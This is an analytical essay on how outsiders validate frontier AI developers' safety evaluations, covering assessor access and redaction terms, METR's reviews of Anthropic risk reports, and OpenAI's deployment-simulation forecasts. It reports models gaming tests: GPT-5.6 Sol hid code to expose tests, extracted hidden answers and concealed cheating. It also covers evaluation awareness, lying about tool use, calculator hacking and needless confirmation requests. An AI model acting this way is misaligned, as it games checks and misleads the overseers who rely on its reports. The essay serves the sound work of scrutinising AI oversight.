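Critics object mainly that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards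 yet, that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but it does not explain why they fall short of a promise OpenAI's chief executive made. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can judge whether a set of deception tests is any good without reading Slack, but it would struggle to discover that staff had discussed an alarming result and left it out of the files. As thezvi observes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

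### Who may edit or block the report

Developers commonly see a report before the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish independently after company review and possible redaction, while the company issued its own summary of their key findings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each participating company a private report and wrote the public version itself. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

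Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so the clause could cover most of the evidence. The letter's signatories would allow redaction only temporarily, and only to protect a short list of interests such as security, privacy and public safety. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some authority over the company, receives the unredacted findings, while the public receives less information.

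Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees' statements only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

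Both organisations kept the right to describe what they could not check. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation. This right matters a lot because readers who know about a gap will not mistake it for a clean result. They still could not tell whether a refusal protected a trade secret or hid a problem. A third party with access to the original, such as a regulator, would have to determine which.

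### Conflicts of interest and the dismissed researchers

A validator's staff may have worked for the developer, own shares in it or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues want validators to disclose financial relationships and want a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the terms of its pilot.

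Bak-Coleman finds several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps do not show that any evaluator softened a finding. The gap on pending job offers is probably the most serious, because an evaluator could be negotiating a salary with the company while writing the report. A ban on such talks during the assessment and for a year afterwards would be simple to write, but it would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts.

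Goodfire has the most visible commercial tie. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and was turned down. He reads the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives, but thinks the project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Since the findings mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, Goodfire is closer to a consultant than a validator.

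OpenAI can also screen the individual assessors on Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A developer needs some power like this to protect its secrets, but it could also use that power to keep out a known critic. The validator could guard against this by publishing how many people the developer rejected and on which of the agreed grounds.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the dispute over their dismissal raises a problem that rules for evaluators do not address. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The three say that the structure of the new assessments makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside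 auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

OpenAI may have had good grounds to dismiss staff over contact with outsiders, and former employees may have grievances that colour their view. But thezvi is right to worry about a chilling effect, because staff who saw colleagues dismissed will be careful about what they tell the next outsider. The open letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. A validator that relies on interviews should ask for the same protection for its interviewees.

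### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed expectations. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to using independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search properly and find nobody qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access after release, to help with monitoring.

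The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match its three descriptions of good practice to their own access levels, with "best practice" as AL1, "the state of the art" as AL2 and "more innovative" methods as AL3. If they are right, a signatory could sometimes meet the standard by letting evaluators send prompts and read the answers.

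California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer can comply by disclosing that it used very few. Two other Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, address the market for auditors. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and would give certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

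ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its four assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the company agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, so nobody could sue a signatory under it for ending its assessments early.

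## Re-examining the original evaluation

Once access and terms are settled, a validator can re-examine the evaluation the developer relied on at release. It can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether outsiders get the same result when they run the test, and whether the test task is a good stand-in for the dangerous one. The first check may need only documents and a few weeks, while the last may need a laboratory.

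### Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs would speed up work on dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. METR examined the argument in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

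Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it inferred that the model would not automate those either and that the overall risk was very low.

The original evaluation depended on the claim about entry-level researchers. Anthropic's models had saturated most of the relevant tests, scoring so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer measure how capable they were. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

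People who put the chance at 45% and people who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous survey would have been compatible with a risk that nobody would call very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such questions accurately. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

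The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input on ruling a higher safety level in or out, and put the key question under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked those five to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Even without pressure, following up only on the answers that implied higher risk is a problem, because anyone who mistakenly understated the risk gets no chance to correct it.

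One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its summary of the original review, METR objects that Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one. After follow-up, 15 of the 16 participants had given answers below 50% and one had not answered, so the accurate claim was that none of those who answered believed the model met the threshold.

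METR also found gaps in the reasoning that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic offered no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, weapons-related biology. A model could also be dangerous without fully automating research. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. METR therefore said it was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

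Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. But since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate R&D in key fields, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since companies that automated their research might not announce it. METR had reasoned similarly in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. It accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible", but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

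So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its published case did not justify it. This distinction matters most for the next model, because a developer that treats a correct conclusion as proof of a sound method may use the same survey again when the true answer is different. Evidence gathered after release also cannot inform the decision to release.

METR wrote two versions of the May review, one that assessed the report as received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The second version omits the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to fix the text. METR recommends the first version to readers, and other validators should follow its example. If only the second existed, the published record would show fewer mistakes than Anthropic made.

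### What METR found in the August report

Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, again rated the risk from automated R&D "low". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR had very different levels of access for its two reviews of this report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the evidence against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. It made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi covers METR's assessment under the heading "METR Questions Risk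 Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

METR had far more evidence for its November review. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with key staff to assess whether Anthropic's models had reached the company's early warning threshold of two years' progress in one. Anthropic had said in August that they had not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

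This disagreement has practical consequences even though METR and Anthropic gave the same risk rating. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and start monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If METR's suspicion is right, those protections were due earlier than Anthropic believed.

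METR set out the evidence in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and, according to Rodriguez, estimated that share at about 80%.

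Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers and less from fully autonomous work. METR had said the February argument left out a possibility close to this one. A company that watched only for full automation could have missed a doubling in its own pace.

The findings also give more reason to distrust staff surveys. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Productivity differs from the company's overall pace, which also depends on computing power and how long experiments take. Still, a validator with only the survey could not have worked out from the twelvefold figure that the pace had doubled, and METR itself called the self-reports hard to interpret.

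Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and which findings depended on it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

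METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's overall rating, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This agreement probably reflects METR's honest judgement rather than deference, because METR also published the miscounted survey and the possible crossing of the threshold, both of which were embarrassing for Anthropic. The redactions are a more serious problem, because they leave the public to take much of the November finding on trust.

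### Do outsiders get the same result?

A sound argument can still rest on a wrong measurement, so a validator may want to run the test again. Two competent teams can test the same model and get different results because they differ in how they elicit its abilities, how they score its answers, or what clues they give it that it is being tested.

**Elicitation.** Much of a model's score depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it act in steps. An outside team will usually get a lower score if its harness is worse or if it cannot switch off the safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. An outsider using the public service would have had only the final model.

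A rerun that scores lower than expected is therefore weak evidence against a developer's high score, but one that scores higher than expected is strong evidence against a claim that a model cannot do something. If an outsider can't get the model to complete the cyber exercise in claim B, and the developer couldn't either, both may have used poor tools. Validators who want to challenge a claim of safety should put their effort into elicitation and publish their set-up, so that the developer can't dismiss a success as a quirk of the test.

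**Scoring rules.** GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a scoring rule. METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR fits a curve to the results:

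chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

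| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the suite can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was identical in all three. To see how this can happen, suppose a suite has ten tasks that take a person about 16 hours each, and a model solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are discarded (two out of five), and 70% if cheating counts as success. On these tasks alone, the horizon would be below 16 hours under the first two rules and above it under the third. Long tasks have the most influence on a high horizon, and discarding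 the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of them, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours.

No single rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated is correct for every purpose. Counting them as failures may understate ability, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting them as successes probably overstates how well the model would do real work, where there is usually no answer hidden in a file. Discarding them could skew the results, because the model may cheat most on the tasks that are hardest for it, though it would be reasonable if the model cheated at random. If the evaluation assesses the danger of hacking, the cheating is itself evidence of the relevant skill.

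The developer should therefore register the scoring rule along with the claim. For claim B, it would have to decide in advance whether Model X counts as completing the exercise if it breaks into the scoring system instead of the target network. Even with a registered rule, evaluators still have to detect the cheating. METR counted every detected attempt as a failure when it calculated its figure of 11.3 hours, but any attempts it missed would count as successes. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so two teams could follow the same scoring rule and still get different results.

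METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, but the conclusion therefore rested partly on the developer's own numbers and partly on the assumption that the model would not depart far from the trend. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also found that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

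A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, may avoid a forbidden action that it would take in real use, or hold back an ability. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in its March review of the sabotage report was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also pointed to some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

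Repeating a test exactly cannot expose this error, since a model that recognises the original will probably recognise the copy. A validator needs to make the test look more like ordinary work. In a hypothetical example, a model misreports what it did in 2 of 200 obviously artificial tasks and in 14 of 200 realistic versions of them. A gap that large would suggest that the artificial test had understated the problem. If there were no gap, the model might be behaving consistently, or it might have recognised both versions as tests.

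Reading the model's reasoning can help to tell these apart. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the working text the model produces before it answers, and METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. If METR had found no such reasoning, that would not have proved that the model was unaware, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour.

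GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour, but METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model did so openly enough for OpenAI to notice and report it. METR might worry more about a later model that appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Repeating the tests would not show whether it had. METR says no traditional pre-deployment evaluation could, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

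### Does the proxy task stand for the real one?

Validators can test claim C, about novices and biological weapons, only through proxy tasks. The cheapest is a set of questions, such as the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), which consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialisms, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. This result does not by itself show that a beginner with such a model could do what previously required an expert.

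Hong and colleagues tested that inference in the laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with large language models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. The investigators had registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

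The primary endpoint, the result by which the researchers had agreed to judge the trial, was completing the whole workflow. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. A 95% interval for the effect of AI, calculated from those counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. This would support the version of claim C that puts the rise below 10 points. But the trial can't rule out a rise of 7 points from 6.6%, which would roughly double the number of people who succeed. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the completion rate less than a third of the time.

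The secondary results slightly favour the group with AI, which had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not included this analysis in their original plan, and the interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. People with AI also seemed more likely to complete the intermediate steps. The trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence that the models gave no help.

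The trial also tested older models, those available in mid-2025, more than a year before Anthropic's August 2026 report. If METR is right that Anthropic has since made about two years' worth of progress in one year, at least on well-specified tasks, the trial is more out of date than its age suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a reply that thezvi quotes in full. The reply gives no figures, so readers cannot compare those trials with this one.

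### Why a surrogate can mislead

Medical researchers have long faced this problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements they use in place of the outcome they care about because they are quicker or easier to obtain. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

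Echt and colleagues (1991) checked this in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. They randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The extra beats did correlate with death. But they were largely a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, an effect that a count of extra beats did not capture. More generally, Fleming and DeMets (1996) explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate can fail because it does not lie on the causal path to the outcome, or because the treatment also affects the outcome by some other route.

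A virology exam could overstate or understate the danger from a model. Among people, exam scores probably predict laboratory skill, because training improves both. A novice with a high-scoring model gets the answers without the training, but still has to handle the equipment, notice when something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and recognise bad advice. The model could also affect the outcome in ways the exam doesn't measure, such as wasting a novice's time with a confident mistake or keeping someone going who would otherwise have given up.

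Doctors trust some surrogates. Blood pressure is a reasonable one for stroke because trials of several kinds of drug have found that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. To validate a virology exam in the same way, researchers would need to run several laboratory trials using models with different scores and check whether the higher-scoring models helped novices more. Hong and colleagues' trial provides only one data point for that comparison.

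Laboratory trials are surrogates too. Someone trying to make a weapon might have more time, money and determination than a volunteer, but would also have to obtain materials and avoid being caught. In medicine, researchers can eventually check a surrogate against deaths. They have no such check for biological weapons, so any inference from laboratory results to a real attack has to rest on argument.

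### What each check can overturn

The three checks can overturn different parts of a developer's case, and depend on its help to different degrees.

| Check | What it can overturn | What outsiders can do alone | What needs the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The step from the stated evidence to the conclusion | Look for gaps in the published report | Raw survey answers, internal records and redacted passages |
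| Repeat test | A reported score, or a claim that a model cannot do something | Test released models through public services | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, raw reasoning and private test questions |
| Proxy | The step from a test score to real danger | Run trials of people using released models | Versions without safeguards, and the developer's own unpublished trials |

Finding a gap in an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false, so METR could criticise the February report heavily and still accept its rating. An outsider could have found some of the faults without help. For instance, Anthropic had disclosed in the system card for Opus 4.6 that five people first gave a different answer. But METR learned about the missing answer only through correspondence with the company.

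Repeating a test can be more decisive, since one well-documented success refutes a claim that a model cannot do something. Outsiders can try this on their own if the model is public and its safeguards don't block the test.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, but they depend least on the developer, and their results can affect many evaluations. If a trial shows that a set of questions poorly predicts what novices can do, every developer that relies on those questions has to reconsider its claims.

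Outsiders can do very little on their own to evaluate models that a company uses only internally. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR included scores from unreleased models, which it could get only from Anthropic.

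## Comparing predictions with behaviour after release

An evaluation's predictions can be inaccurate even if its reasoning passes every check, so a validator has to compare them with what the model does once people are using it. OpenAI has tried this on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, and then measured how often they did. Because the forecasts are rates, anyone with the data can score them.

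### How deployment simulation works

Developers usually test models on prompts written or chosen to be difficult. Failure rates on such prompts are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Deployment simulation starts instead from conversations that people had with the previous model.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and delete everything after it.
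2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader for each behaviour. The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking, with fixed instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the rates.

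If the researchers changed a grader's instructions between steps 4 and 5, they could not tell whether the model or the grader had caused a difference in the results.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as presenting invented facts as true. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes.

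The simulation covers only one reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction to the new model. People may learn over several messages how to talk a model into something, and the simulation captures this only if the old conversation already contained the persuasion. Williams and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

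### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score in the study is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller:

error = max(predicted / observed, observed / predicted)

If error is measured as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 2 whether the observed rate is 5 or 20. This ratio suits safety work better than subtraction, which would treat a forecast of 2 against an observed rate of 12 the same as a forecast of 300 against an observed rate of 310.

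The ratio breaks down when a grader finds no cases, because nobody can divide by zero. Williams and colleagues therefore smooth their counts. If the grader flags K replies out of N, they use

rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1)

With no cases in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000. A single case triples it to 0.75, so large prediction errors on very rare behaviours may be due to chance.

Multiplicative error also ignores how much data lies behind a rate. For their formal tests, the researchers used the binomial log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For a predicted rate p, the loss per reply is

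loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss is better. Forecasters get the lowest expected loss by stating the rate they believe, rather than a more extreme or more cautious one.

The two scores can rank errors differently. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 for a behaviour called calculator hacking. But fabricated facts were so much more common that the 2.5-fold error added about 1.4 times as much to the loss as the 21-fold error. A validator should ask for both scores, because an average log-likelihood can hide a large relative error on a rare behaviour, and the rare behaviour may be the more dangerous one.

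### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
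| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method predicted lying about tools best, a behaviour that resembles the one in claim A. The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. The method did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the graders found 35.2. A developer who relied on this forecast would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

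OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the releases, and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, even a forecaster who knew only which were common and which were rare would get a high correlation.

The researchers compared deployment simulation with two alternatives. One is OpenAI's existing tests, which use "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. When the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that the challenging prompts got wrong were ties on extremism,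 where no model had failed any prompt. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts in advance. The simulation predicted all four correctly and the challenging prompts predicted two, which is promising but rests on very few cases.

The other alternative was to assume that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It had the lower loss on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher (P = 0.66) because of its error on fabricated facts.

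Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the behaviours that changed most. It gave the better prediction for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but the researchers identified them using the observed rates. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so a developer can't decide to trust the simulation only for those.

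The method may be more useful for finding problems that no one had thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have caught it before release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. The audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. The researchers calculated that it should have caught any behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000, a rate that would have produced about 20 cases in their sample. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for that sensitivity is that the audit caught one fairly common behaviour.

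### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start asking the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of prefixes, one from GPT-5.2's users and one from its own:

predicted / observed = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / observed rate)

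The first ratio on the right reflects the change in conversations, because the model and the simulation are the same in both rates. The second reflects flaws in the simulation, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. These errors can cancel out. For example, if the new conversations doubled a behaviour and the simulation overstated it by a factor of two, the forecast would match the observed rate. A validator who checked only the final rates would miss both errors, and the next forecast could be four times too high or too low if both errors were in the same direction.

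Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that without these flaws, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

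A developer can also test for these flaws before release by simulating a model that is already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own traffic. A validator should ask for this figure with every forecast, but it does not cover changes in what users do, which can be considerable. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation. A developer that could choose which weeks to measure could therefore make its forecasts look more accurate, which is a reason to fix the measurement period in the register of claims.

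### Whether the model can tell

Simulated conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into real use and evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic.

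The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about being overseen or graded. These occurred in 0.12% of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was again close to the real one. In traditional evaluations, they occurred in 0.84% to 76% of transcripts, depending on the type of evaluation. This is strong evidence that evaluation awareness distorts simulated conversations less than it distorts traditional evaluations.

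The evidence is weaker for agents, which use tools to act on other systems. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the tools have to be simulated too. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, does this for its customer-service agents. The bank's engineers replace any tool that could change a record with a stand-in that returns made-up responses, so they don't test the side effects of the agents' actions.

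For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, using another model with access to a copy of the original code to simulate the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the reruns and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so some of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which a judge model saw a real transcript and a simulated one, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected of a perfect simulation.

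### What outsiders can do with public conversations

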